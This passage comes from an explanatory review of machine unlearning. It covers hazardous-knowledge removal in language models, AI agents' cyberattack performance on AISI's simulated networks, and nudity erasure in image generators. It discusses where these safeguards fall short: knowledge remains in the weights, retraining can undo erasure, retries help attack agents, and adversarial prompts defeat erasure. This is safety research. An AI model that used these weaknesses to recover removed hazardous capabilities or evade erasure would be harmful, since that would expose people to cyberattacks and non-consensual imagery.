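| NPO | 2.5 | 0.0 | 16.9 | 5.4 | 0.0 |

This is more serious evidence against unlearning. The RMU and NPO models hardly ever refused to answer. Their answers were usually wrong, but some of the wrong ones still contained specifics. Graders flagged 38.7 percent of RMU's replies and 8.5 percent of Token Inoculation's on the 142 questions whose correct answers they considered actionable. The comparison rests on one run of each method, and wrong instructions may hinder an attacker more than they help. But a developer can't count on every error to hinder an attacker, and RMU's replies were also correct more often than Token Inoculation's.

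Token Inoculation caused collateral damage. The Token Inoculation model refused 30 percent of the virology questions, which the RMU model did not refuse. But it answered more virology questions correctly than the RMU model, and it refused far fewer than the model with refusal training alone.

Lee and colleagues tested whether knowledge makes refusals more precise by varying the share of correct answers in the second stage of training from 30 to 100 percent. Across 24 runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions while answering harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.54. This supports their claim, but a correlation of that size leaves much of the variation unexplained. Training on wrong answers may also have impaired the models in other ways.

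Lee and colleagues accept that the knowledge is still in the weights, and limit their proposal to models that a company serves through its own interface, where users see only the outputs. In their tests, typing the marker into a question did not unlock the answers, and it raised the refusal rate slightly, from 86.3 to 88.8 percent. Someone who obtained the weights would face no such obstacle, and would have a model that had been trained to give hazardous answers.

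Li and colleagues suggested in 2024 that companies hosting a model serve an unlearned version to the public and the original to approved users, such as researchers, after checking who they are. A chemist with a legitimate need could then get full answers, so unlearning would not have to be perfectly selective. Marking might achieve something similar with a single model, if the company supplied the marker only for approved users. Open-weight developers can use neither arrangement, because everyone who downloads the model gets the same weights. For chemistry, that leaves them with methods like TAR, which make the model worse at other tasks, or keeping the specialist material out of the training data.

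## Can the ability to carry out cyberattacks be unlearned?

Someone can know a lot about computer security without being able to break into anything. Security knowledge includes facts such as what a type of flaw is called or what a tool does. An attacker also has to explore an unfamiliar network, notice a weakness, write a program that exploits it, work out why the program failed, and repeat much of this on the next machine. Unlearning experiments have tested models on facts and short questions about code, but apparently not on carrying out an attack.

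### What the WMDP cyber questions test

The cyber part of WMDP tests more than memory. Of its 1,987 questions, 881 (44 percent) are in categories about reading source code, reading assembly code (the low-level instructions a processor runs) and interpreting network traffic. Another 454 cover exploitation and what an attacker does afterwards, mainly through questions about common software frameworks. Li and colleagues also included a few tasks in writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), but only very simple ones.

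Li and colleagues filtered the GitHub passages for the forget set, keeping those with enough procedural detail or code for a reader to act on and rejecting general textbook material. They did not select for records of a whole attack, including its false starts and corrections.

RMU reduces models' accuracy on the cyber questions to near the level of random guessing. But Li and colleagues warn that multiple-choice tests may miss hazards that appear only when a model attempts a whole task, and that a low score after unlearning could create a false sense of safety.

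### How well models attack a simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures the practical skill more directly. In some of its tests, called capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, succeeded at them 73 percent of the time.

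Each challenge tests particular skills in isolation, so AISI also built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours, AISI estimates. In April 2026, Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

The results had improved by May, when AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

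These networks are easier targets than many real ones because the model starts with access, nobody defends the networks, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

Past results on these tests suggest that a model can know a lot about security and still have little practical skill. GPT-4 scored 55.3 percent on the WMDP cyber questions in 2024, about 30 points above guessing. Yet according to AISI, the best models of that time could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. This comparison doesn't show whether a model can lose the knowledge and keep the skill.

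### Why a chance score says little about an attack

A multiple-choice question allows one answer and gives no feedback. An agent, a model that uses tools and sees the results, can often try something, read the error message and try again.

Suppose an agent has a 25 percent chance of choosing the right action at each of 32 steps, the same as guessing on WMDP. With one try per step, it will almost never finish. If it can try each step up to 20 times and can tell when an attempt has worked, its chance of finishing is

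$$\left(1 - 0.75^{20}\right)^{32} \approx 0.90$$

Real attempts aren't independent, and some steps are much harder than others, so the figure only illustrates how much retries can matter. It also assumes that nobody notices up to 20 attempts at each step, which is realistic in AISI's simulation but not on a network with an alert security team.

If a single mistake ends the attack, unlearning that made a model slightly less reliable could stop many attacks while hardly changing its WMDP score. An agent that succeeds at each step 99 percent of the time finishes all 32 steps in 72 percent of attempts, but at 95 percent per step it finishes in only 19 percent. Because a WMDP score can overstate or understate how much unlearning reduces a model's ability to carry out attacks, researchers need to test unlearned models on the tasks themselves.

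### Has anyone tested an unlearned model on attack tasks?

No published study appears to have tested whether unlearning removes a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The available studies of cyber unlearning use multiple-choice questions or written requests, mostly with small models. A model with 7 or 8 billion weights would probably complete few steps of a long attack even before unlearning, so it would have little skill to lose. A useful experiment would test a model that can complete long attacks, before and after unlearning, with the same budget each time.

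Of the question-based studies, *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (Lang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing applied knowledge. GPT-4o wrote its roughly 34,000 questions from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, and seven doctoral students checked them. About 8,000 describe a scenario and require the model to combine techniques. The study estimated how well each model had mastered different parts of the subject before and after unlearning. The overall estimates were similar whether they were based on all the questions or only the harder ones, which suggests that unlearning affected applied knowledge as well as recall, although the models were only tested on answering questions.

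Their results also show that average accuracy can hide which knowledge survives unlearning. After NPO with a retain term, Llama-3-8B's average accuracy fell from 62.0 to 50.1 percent, but its estimated knowledge of reconnaissance (gathering information about a target) hardly changed. Their similar claim about a model that scored only 16.8 percent is less convincing, because that score is lower than guessing would produce and it is hard to infer what a model knows from answers that poor.

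Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, tested unlearned models as agents, but on facts about made-up authors rather than cyberattack skills. They applied three gradient-based methods to two models with 8 billion weights, then gave the six resulting models a memory store, a search tool or both. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by how many words matched the correct answer.

With the memory store, five of the six models scored higher on the forgotten facts. The largest rise was from 16.8 to 30.1, compared with 43.6 before unlearning. Lin and colleagues conclude that memory can restore forgotten answers. However, according to a figure caption in their paper, the memory store held no record of the author to be forgotten, so it is unclear where the recovered words came from.

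Every model scored lower with the search tool, with the average falling from 29.7 to 12.9 on forgotten facts and from 34.9 to 17.3 on retained ones. Unlearning may have damaged the models' ability to use the tool, which would matter for cyberattacks too. But Lin and colleagues didn't give the original models the tool, so unlearning may not have caused the drop.

### The re-derivation argument

With no direct test, expectations about cyber unlearning depend largely on an argument:

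1. Skill at cyberattacks is mostly general programming and reasoning.
2. Unlearning removes specific facts.
3. A capable model can work those facts out again or look them up.
4. Unlearning therefore leaves much of the skill in place.

If carrying out cyberattacks were largely a form of programming, one would expect models to improve at both at similar rates, and AISI's estimates fit this. AISI measures the length of cyber task, in human working time, that the best models complete 80 percent of the time. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For software engineering, it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months, using data from METR, a non-profit that takes similar measurements. But more computing power or better training could also have improved two separate skills at once, and both trends are based on only a few models.

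Lang and colleagues go further and argue that harmful abilities come from a diffuse combination of training signals, so retraining a model on cleaned data would not remove them. They give this as a reason for their approach but don't test it. The claim seems most plausible for finding flaws in code, which is also part of ordinary debugging. It is less plausible for operating specialised attack software, which requires knowing particular commands.

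**Does unlearning remove only facts?** It is fair to say so of CIR, which works from a list of facts, but not of blunter methods such as RMU. RMU disrupts the model's activations on text that resembles the forget set, whatever the task. An agent might therefore fail halfway through an attack because the text it was reading resembled hacking instructions, even if it could still program normally elsewhere. Nobody seems to have tested this. If it did happen, a defender using the same model to study an attack would probably have the same problem.

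A model may be able to regain unlearned attack knowledge from outside sources. Attackers often exploit flaws that became known after a model's training ended, so a useful attack agent already has to work with information that isn't in its weights. Much of the documentation for security tools is public, and users can paste it into a prompt. However, a company can restrict what a model it hosts is able to look up. The agent also has to know what to look for, which is harder if it has forgotten that a technique exists.

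Working out facts from general principles takes a more capable model. After unlearning, a small model may therefore fail at a task that a more capable one would find another way to do. If so, experiments on small models overestimate how much protection unlearning would give in the models that pose the greatest risk.

The argument gives good reason to doubt that unlearning could eliminate attack skill, especially in advanced models. Unlearning could still have some effect, because recovering a removed fact takes time and may fail.

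### Is it worth slowing attackers down?

Delaying an attack can be valuable. On AISI's simulated network, models completed more steps when they could process more tokens, up to the limit of 100 million. An agent that had undergone unlearning would use some of those tokens on searches and failed attempts, so the same attack would take more tokens. This would hinder novices most, because they can't supply the missing fact themselves. Li and colleagues likewise expect unlearning to reduce attacks by low-skilled people in particular.

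Unlearning would hinder experts less than novices. Ronchetti points out that someone who has already narrowed a problem to a few options could still use a model that can answer multiple-choice questions to pick the right one. Li and colleagues note that finding a flaw and writing an exploit for a valuable target may take years, but once someone packages the exploit in a common framework, people with far less skill can use it. Slowing down most attackers therefore helps less if a few of them supply exploits to the rest.

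The delay may also be short. If unlearning halved the length of the tasks a model could complete, progress at AISI's February rate would make up the difference in 4.7 months, even if developers applied the same unlearning to each new model. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well ahead of that trend. A few months could still give organisations time to install security updates, so slowing attackers seems worthwhile if it does little to hinder defenders.

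### Would true forgetting be enough?

In their July 2026 survey, Shankar and colleagues propose a standard for how thorough unlearning should be. They use "cyber defense" to mean protecting people from harmful content stored in a language model, which is broader than preventing cyberattacks. They sort the threats into five categories and give the minimum defence for each.

| Threat | Access an attacker needs | Minimum defence |
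|---|---|---|
| Memorised personal information | Prompts and some knowledge of the model's design | Weaken the information inside the model |
| Hazardous knowledge, including attack techniques | Anything from prompts alone to full access to the weights | True forgetting |
| Copyrighted text | Prompts alone | Suppress the output |
| Invented facts | Ordinary use | Weaken the associations inside the model |
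| Backdoors, which make a hidden trigger produce harmful output | Full access, or knowledge of the trigger | True forgetting |

True forgetting means matching a model retrained without the forget set, and Shankar and colleagues conclude that no method they reviewed achieves it.

The survey calls gradient ascent and its variants the main methods used against hazardous knowledge. This doesn't match the WMDP paper it cites on the subject, in which Li and colleagues introduced RMU, a representation-based method, for that purpose. In their comparison, LLMU, the method based on gradient ascent, lowered Zephyr-7B's cyber score only from 44.0 to 39.5 percent, while reducing its conversation score from 7.33 to 1.00 out of 10. The survey's observation that most evaluations assume an attacker who can only send prompts is better supported, since Li and colleagues designed RMU mainly for that situation.

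A model that has truly forgotten its hacking instructions might still be able to carry out parts of a cyberattack, using skills it built from harmless material such as ordinary code. All five categories concern harmful associations in a model, and none covers such skills. A model retrained without any hacking instructions would therefore meet the survey's standard for unlearning them, even if it had these skills.

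### What defenders lose

Defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Li and colleagues give the example of software that detects unusual network activity. Understanding how it works helps a company spot intruders, but it also helps intruders avoid detection. They therefore think WMDP's biology questions may be more useful than its cyber questions for guiding unlearning.

In their own results, RMU lowered Mixtral-8x7B's accuracy on MMLU's computer security questions from 80 to 58 percent, a loss of 40 percent of its accuracy above guessing. The loss was even larger in Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. Accuracy on college computer science questions held up much better, and in Mixtral it rose from 64 to 67 percent, so the damage was mainly to security knowledge.

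Lang and colleagues found that unlearning can also damage a model's knowledge of ordinary computing. Their questions on knowledge the model should retain cover subjects such as data structures and computer organisation. The table gives the percentage of questions Llama-3-8B answered correctly.

| Method | Attack questions | Ordinary computer science | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.0 | 57.2 | 62.2 |
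| GradDiff | 16.8 | 30.2 | 59.8 |
| NPO | 29.8 | 33.4 | 23.0 |
| NPO with a retain term | 50.1 | 55.3 | 60.0 |
| RMU | 58.7 | 56.6 | 61.1 |

GradDiff removed 84 percent of the model's above-chance accuracy in ordinary computer science, but lowered its MMLU score by only 2.4 points. NPO with a retain term was more selective. It removed about a third of the above-chance accuracy on attack questions and 6 percent in ordinary computer science, but most of the attack knowledge remained. RMU had little effect here, despite its success on WMDP.

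Accuracy on attack questions and accuracy on ordinary computer science questions had a correlation of 0.97 across both models and all eight methods. This overstates how hard it is to separate the two subjects, because some methods broke the models altogether and lowered every score.

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a better trade-off. Its method, LIRA, greatly reduced performance on WMDP's offensive security questions, with minimal loss in general computing and on MMLU. LIRA's training data were questions and answers made from the WMDP cyber texts, so they were closer in form to the test than RMU's. General computing is also easier to protect than defensive security, which overlaps more with attack knowledge.

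None of these studies measures whether cyber unlearning makes a model worse at reviewing code, fixing a flaw or investigating a break-in. LIRA does test the writing of harmless code, but in a separate experiment on removing a backdoor. This gap matters because defenders already use models for such work. AISI reports that defenders have made significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has published advice on using models to find them.

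If a company kept the original model for approved users, as Li and colleagues suggest, an established security firm could probably still get full help from it. A volunteer who maintains free software and wants to check it for flaws might find it harder to get approval.

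## How is sexual content erased from image generators?

Concept erasure is a form of unlearning for image generators that targets a concept, such as nudity or a painter's style, instead of particular training pictures. Researchers concerned about sexual harm mostly erase adult nudity as a stand-in for abusive imagery. Erasing one person's likeness is a separate task. Most of the evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open-weight model released in 2022.

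### Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which needs only the name of the concept. It reverses a technique that image generators already use, called classifier-free guidance. At each step the denoiser estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt. The difference between the two estimates is what the prompt contributes, and the software exaggerates it:

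$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(x_t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t)]$$

Here $x_t$ is the partly denoised picture, and the guidance scale $\alpha$ is greater than 1. ESD trains the model to push in the opposite direction when the prompt names the erased concept.

The derivation starts from the probabilities a developer would like the new model to have. Let $P^*(x)$ be the original model's probability of producing picture $x$, and $P^*(c \mid x)$ the probability that the concept describes that picture. The new model should make a picture less likely the better the concept fits it:

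$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P^*(x)}{P^*(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The constant $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. By Bayes' rule, $P^*(c \mid x) = P^*(x \mid c)\,P(c)/P^*(x)$. Taking logarithms and then the gradient with respect to the picture removes $P(c)$, which doesn't depend on $x$, and leaves

$$\nabla \log P_\theta(x) = \nabla \log P^*(x) - \eta\,[\nabla \log P^*(x \mid c) - \nabla \log P^*(x)]$$

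Each of these gradients points from a noisy picture towards more probable ones. At a given noise level, the denoiser's noise estimate is the same quantity multiplied by a negative constant, so noise estimates can replace the gradients. This gives the training target:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) \leftarrow \epsilon^*(x_t) - \eta\,[\epsilon^*(x_t, c) - \epsilon^*(x_t)]$$

Suppose one entry of the noise estimate is 0.2 with an empty prompt and 0.5 with the concept's name. The concept contributes 0.3, so the target is $0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$ with $\eta = 1$ and $0.2 - 3 \times 0.3 = -0.7$ with $\eta = 3$.

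Guidance then magnifies the reversal. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model would use $0.2 + 7.5 \times 0.3 = 2.45$. If the edited model still predicts 0.2 for an empty prompt, it will use $0.2 + 7.5 \times (-0.3) = -2.05$, so prompting for the concept now pushes the image away from it.

During training, the edited model generates partly denoised pictures from the concept's name, so nobody has to collect explicit images. A frozen copy of the original model supplies the two estimates used to compute the target. Gandikota and colleagues used 1,000 updates, each with one picture. The loss measures the distance to a definite target, so training can't increase the error without limit, as gradient ascent does in language models. However, the loss has no retain term to protect other concepts.

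### Why nudity is erased outside the text layers

The denoiser reads the prompt through its cross-attention layers. Its other layers work on the picture itself, including the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the picture to one another. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the word was in the prompt, while self-attention contributed in both cases.

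ESD has two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, which suits erasing a painter's style. It removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him and barely affects other painters. ESD-u changes the other layers and also removes some of Van Gogh's style from pictures in the manner of other artists.

This spillover is a drawback when erasing painters' styles but useful when erasing nudity, which often appears in response to prompts that never mention it. For *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), experts labeled about 8,000 generated pictures for nudity, violence and horror. Prompts that a text classifier rated as harmless or mildly negative produced unsafe pictures about half the time, while most prompts it rated as clearly offensive produced safe ones. An erasure that works only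 when the prompt contains an explicit word would miss much of the unsafe content.

*Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) disputes the need to train layers outside cross-attention. Its method trains only the cross-attention layers and reduced nudity far more than ESD-x did. The paper suggests that ESD's main weakness is its reversed target, not its choice of layers. The comparison shows that a better target helps, but it doesn't show that the choice of layers is unimportant. With ESD's target, the choice clearly matters in Stable Diffusion 1.4, where Chen, Chen and colleagues found that ESD-u removed 64 percent of nudity and ESD-x removed 42 percent.

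### Other ways to change the weights

SalUn, a gradient-based method, changes only some of the weights to limit the damage. According to Chen, Chen and colleagues, it first uses unsafe pictures to find the weights most involved in producing them, then trains those weights to associate the concept with safe pictures. Unlike ESD, it requires a collection of explicit images.

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) calculates new cross-attention weights directly, with no gradient updates. The developer pairs each prompt containing the concept with a harmless substitute, such as an empty prompt. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model*, give the typical form of the problem. Let the columns of $X$ be the text features of the unwanted prompts, those of $Y$ the features of their substitutes, and $W_0$ the original weights. The new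 weights minimise

$$\|WX - W_0Y\|^2 + \|W - W_0\|^2$$

The first term makes the new weights treat the unwanted prompt as the old weights treated the substitute. The second keeps the new weights close to the old ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer in one step:

$$W^* = W_0\,(YX^{\top} + I)(XX^{\top} + I)^{-1}$$

With single numbers in place of matrices, let $W_0 = 1$, $X = 3$ and $Y = 1$. The formula gives $W^* = (3 + 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.4$, so the output for the unwanted prompt drops from 3 to $0.4 \times 3 = 1.2$. A perfect substitution would produce 1, and the gap of 0.2 remains because the formula also keeps the new weight near the old one.

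Chen, Wang and colleagues think this remainder allows nudity to reappear when prompts are complicated. Their method, ErasePro, requires an exact match, $WX = W_0Y$, and finds the smallest weight change that achieves it. In the example, the new weight is one third. ErasePro also starts in the text encoder and works forward layer by layer, because changes to later layers damage picture quality more. The match is exact only for the text features in $X$, so a prompt that implies nudity in other words may still produce it.

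Subspace projection removes a direction from the text features. In SAFER, the method that Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) present in *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection*, the developer starts with a reference picture and trains a made-up word that reproduces its content. The developer puts this word into many different prompts and finds the main direction, $u$, that their text features share. With $u$ scaled to length 1, the projection

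$$P = I - uu^{\top}$$

deletes whatever part of a prompt's features lies along $u$. SAFER then builds $P$ into the cross-attention weights. Ronchetti's OBU used the same formula in language models for the opposite purpose, to protect the harmless directions from change.

One direction rarely covers a whole concept, so SAFER repeats the process with more reference pictures and multiplies the projections together. This product removes every direction completely only if the directions are perpendicular. Otherwise, a later projection can put back a little of what an earlier one removed.

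In tests on ten kinds of everyday object, a classifier recognised the erased object in 8.2 percent of SAFER's pictures, down from 98.6 percent. The figure was 8.0 percent when the prompt used synonyms for the object. Recognition of the other nine objects fell from 98.6 to 91.1 percent.

| Method | What the developer supplies | What changes | How it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | The concept's name | Denoiser, either cross-attention or the other layers | Gradients of a loss on the predicted noise |
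| SalUn | Safe and unsafe pictures | Selected weights in the denoiser | Gradients, for choosing the weights and for training them |
| UCE | Pairs of prompts | Cross-attention weights | Representations of the prompt, by direct calculation |
| ErasePro | Pairs of prompts | Text encoder and cross-attention weights | Representations of the prompt, by direct calculation |
| SAFER | Reference pictures and prompts | Cross-attention weights | Representations of the prompt, by projection |

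The three representation-based methods change how the model handles the prompt but don't change the layers that process the image. They probably do more to break the link between words and nudity than to remove the model's ability to generate it.

Gandikota and colleagues, like Chen, Zhu and colleagues, present their edits as safe to release with open weights because users can't disable them the way they can disable a filter. However, users can still retrain the model.

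### The I2P test

The standard test uses 4,703 prompts from Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P). They come from a search for 26 keywords and phrases on a website of real users' prompts. A researcher generates one picture per prompt and checks it with NudeNet, a detector that marks exposed body parts.

With this test, Gandikota and colleagues found exposed body parts in 796 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 134 after ESD-u, a reduction of 83 percent. Chen, Wang and colleagues counted exposed regions instead of pictures, and one picture can have several. The table below shows their results, with a second column that leaves out feet, armpits and bellies. The last column is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of real pictures with those of pictures generated from captions of ordinary scenes. Lower is better. AC, short for Ablating Concepts, is a gradient-based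 method from 2023 that trains a model to treat the unwanted concept like a harmless one.

| Model | All exposed regions | Without feet, armpits and bellies | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 1,234 | 573 | 26.06 |
| ESD-x | 811 | 367 | not given |
| UCE | 372 | 143 | 27.94 |
| ESD-u | 317 | 143 | not given |
| AC | 291 | 66 | not given |
| ErasePro, weaker setting | 224 | 100 | 27.33 |
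| ErasePro, stronger setting | 180 | 72 | 29.64 |

The stronger version of ErasePro removed 85 percent of the regions, but FID rose by 14 percent. It has the lowest total, but more than half of the original model's 1,234 regions were feet, armpits and bellies. Without those, AC does slightly better, with 66 regions to ErasePro's 72. Counting ordinary body parts lets a method score better by covering people up or not drawing them at all.

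The ranking also depends on the prompts. When Chen, Wang and colleagues explicitly prompted for nudity, a classifier still detected nudity in 99 percent of UCE's pictures, 64 percent of AC's and none of ErasePro's. But UCE had removed 70 percent of the exposed regions on I2P, where many prompts are less direct.

Most I2P prompts don't produce nudity even in the original model. The set also covers violence, self-harm, hate and other subjects, and experts working with Chen, Chen and colleagues saw nudity in only 15.5 percent of the pictures made from it, about 730. The test therefore measures how often ordinary users would encounter nudity more than how easily a determined user could get it.

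### How reliable is the detector?

Chen, Chen and colleagues compared NudeNet's results with their experts' labels across all four of their sets of unsafe prompts. They matched on 81.8 percent of pictures. This is a poor result, because the experts saw nudity in only 16 percent, so a detector that never reported nudity would have matched their labels on 84 percent.

Gandikota and colleagues noticed that NudeNet often detected male genitals that weren't there. They checked the images by hand and found that ESD had removed male genitals completely. A raw count of NudeNet's detections can therefore understate a method's success as well as overstate it.

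For their comparisons, Chen, Chen and colleagues switched to a model that answers questions about pictures, which matched the experts better overall. Using this model, they found that ESD-u removed 64 or 72 percent of nudity on I2P, depending on how many words the developer used to define the concept. Chen, Wang and colleagues, who counted regions, found that ESD-u removed 74 percent. These figures are broadly similar, but the two groups' results for a model trained on filtered data are not.

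### Filtering the data did not prevent nudity

Stability AI filtered explicit pictures out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. This should be more thorough than editing a finished model, but it takes a lot of computing, which Gandikota and colleagues put at 150,000 hours on graphics processors. The model still produced 417 pictures with exposed body parts on I2P, about half as many as version 1.4 and three times as many as ESD-u.

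Version 2.1 used a less aggressive filter. Chen, Wang and colleagues report a total of 317 exposed regions for it, but their figures for the separate body parts add up to 372. Either total is at least 70 percent below that of version 1.4. Using their question-answering model, Chen, Chen and colleagues found a reduction of only 12 percent on the same prompts, and 4 percent across all four sets. Part of the gap may arise because Chen, Wang and colleagues counted regions instead of pictures, but a difference this large suggests that the two classifiers also differ in what they label as nudity.

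Both groups agree that the filtered model still produces nudity, so the finding doesn't depend on which classifier is right. The experiments don't establish why the model still does this. The filter may have missed explicit pictures among the billions in the dataset, or the model may have pieced nudity together from pictures the filter allowed. Developers have also proposed filtering children out of the training data, for a different purpose.

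### What erasure does to other pictures

Stronger erasure damages more of the model. Gandikota and colleagues varied ESD-u's strength and checked whether a classifier could still recognise ordinary objects in the resulting images.

| Strength ($\eta$) | Nudity removed (%) | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | 7 |
| 3 | 88 | 14 |
| 10 | 92 | 34 |

The strongest setting leaves 8 percent of the original nudity, compared with 17 percent at the weakest, but does about five times as much damage to images of ordinary objects.

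FID can miss this kind of damage. At the weakest setting, ESD-u's FID was better than the original model's, 13.68 against 14.50. Gandikota and colleagues suggest this is because the real pictures used for comparison contain no nudity, so images from a model that avoids nudity resemble them more closely. FID scores from different papers also aren't comparable. For the original model, Gandikota and colleagues report 14.50, while Chen, Wang and colleagues report 26.06.

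Erasure can also remove only a concept's most recognisable features. When Gandikota and colleagues erased churches, the model mostly stopped drawing crosses but still drew churches, and a classifier recognised 54 percent of them as churches, down from 74 percent before. If nudity were partly erased in the same way, a detector trained on typical examples could miss what remained, though nudity may be easier to erase than churches.

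### Thirteen methods compared

In the broadest test of nudity erasure among these studies, Chen, Chen and colleagues compared 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. One of them, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), is not unlearning, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged and steers each picture away from unsafe content during generation. Another, AU, retrains the text encoder while an automated attacker searches for prompts that defeat the erasure.

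The table shows the reduction in nudity on I2P, as measured by the question-answering model. FID and CLIPScore are calculated on images generated from ordinary captions. A higher CLIPScore means that an image matches its caption better.

| Method | Nudity removed (%) | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLD, maximum setting | 97.0 | 23.4 | 25.2 |
| SalUn, 200 training pictures | 80.9 | 18.1 | 25.5 |
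| AU | 72.1 | 20.7 | 24.1 |
| SLD, medium setting | 67.2 | 20.0 | 25.9 |
| UCE | 64.6 | 18.9 | 26.0 |
| ESD-u | 64.0 | 15.3 | 25.3 |
| ESD-x | 42.2 | 19.0 | 25.6 |

SalUn looks like the best compromise here, but its result depends heavily on how many pictures it trains on. It removed 25 percent of nudity when trained on 20 pictures and 97 percent when trained on 1,000, but with 1,000 its FID rose to 23.7, about the same as SLD's at the maximum setting. SalUn also removed ordinary body parts more thoroughly than sexual ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues think it learns from the explicit pictures to associate the whole body with nudity.

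Some methods did much worse at erasing several concepts at once. When the researchers targeted nudity, violence and horror together, ESD-u reduced unsafe pictures on I2P by only 6 percent. They used each method's recommended settings, so tuning might help. Still, developers can't assume that a method that removes nudity will work when they target other concepts too.

Chen, Chen and colleagues also ranked the methods on training time, resistance to hostile prompts and damage to other content. No method did well on everything, but they judged AU and SLD at its medium setting the most stable overall.

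SLD is a weak defense against deliberate misuse. On prompts designed to get around erasure, its medium setting reduced nudity by 3 percent, while AU reduced it by 92 percent. Users of an open-weight model can also switch SLD off. AU is the better choice for an open release, though it took ten hours to train on one graphics processor and has the lowest CLIPScore in the table.

### Newer image generators

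A newer kind of image generator, the visual autoregressive model, builds a picture from tokens, as a language model builds text, rather than by removing noise. It begins with a single token for the whole picture and then predicts finer and finer grids of tokens, each based on the coarser ones before it.

In *SACE*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to erase nudity from Infinity-8B, a model of this type. Applying a method designed for diffusion models to every grid ruined the pictures. They then measured the model's attention to the concept's name at each stage. Nearly all of it came at the first token, and attention at the later stages was about one ten-thousandth as large. This is an empirical finding that they illustrate with one pair of concepts, although they call it an axiom.

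Their method, also called SACE, therefore trains the model only on its prediction of the first token. For prompts that mention nudity, the first loss term moves this prediction towards the one for a matching neutral prompt. A second term limits how uncertain the prediction may become, because a very uncertain model picks tokens almost at random. A third keeps the predictions for neutral prompts as they were.

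To avoid relying on NudeNet alone, the researchers asked 200 people to judge 100 pictures from each method. They also applied the diffusion methods only to the first token, because those methods otherwise produced no meaningful pictures. The last column shows the number of exposed breasts, male chests and genitals on I2P.

| Method | Judged to show nudity (%) | FID | Sensitive regions on I2P |
|---|---|---|---|
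| Infinity-8B, unedited | 97.7 | 25.3 | 282 |
| ESD-x | 7.2 | 52.2 | 77 |
| SACE | 17.5 | 23.5 | 71 |
| UCE | 51.7 | 22.8 | 233 |
| ESD-u | 81.7 | 40.9 | 350 |

Of the two versions of ESD, ESD-u works better against nudity in Stable Diffusion, but the order reversed on Infinity-8B, which is not a diffusion model. ESD-u increased the number of exposed regions in Infinity-8B's images. Human judges rated ESD-x best at suppressing nudity, but it ruined the images. A method's record on diffusion models is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform on a different architecture.

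SACE has the best balance in this comparison, which its own developers ran. They report its FID as 26.0 in the text and 23.5 in the table, both close to the unedited model's score. After the erasure, which Yang and colleagues describe as surgical, people still saw nudity in about one picture in six, so a user who kept trying would probably soon get a nude image.

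## Can a model unlearn non-consensual intimate imagery?

No forget set of images can separate NCII from intimate images made with consent. If a woman lets a friend generate a realistic nude picture of her, and someone else later generates an identical one without asking, only the second is NCII.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which bans certain AI systems that produce NCII, requires the person's explicit consent "for that generation or manipulation". Consent to one picture therefore doesn't cover another, so even a complete list of people who had ever consented wouldn't show which pictures a model should produce.

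Unlearning can only change how a model responds to what it receives. Write $r$ for a request, including the prompt and any uploaded photograph, and $\theta$ for the model's weights. The chance that the model produces an intimate image is

$$P(\text{intimate image} \mid r, \theta)$$

and consent appears nowhere in it. If unlearning cuts this chance by 90 percent for some request, it does so for everyone who sends that request, whether or not the person depicted agreed. Some prompts do reveal a lack of consent, and a model could learn to refuse those, but most users have no reason to mention it.

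NCII combines sexual content, an identifiable real person and the absence of consent. Unlearning can reach only the first two.

| Part of the definition | Where the information is | What unlearning can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | The model's weights | Make it rarer, for every user |
| An identifiable real person | The weights, if the model has learned the person's face; otherwise the user's photograph | Remove faces the model has learned |
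| Absence of consent | Outside the model and the picture | Nothing |

### Erasing sexual content altogether

A model that can't draw a naked body can't draw one with a real person's face. Erasing sexual content therefore protects everyone, and the developer doesn't need to know who is at risk. It should also help when a user uploads a photograph of someone in clothes, because the model has to generate the body underneath.

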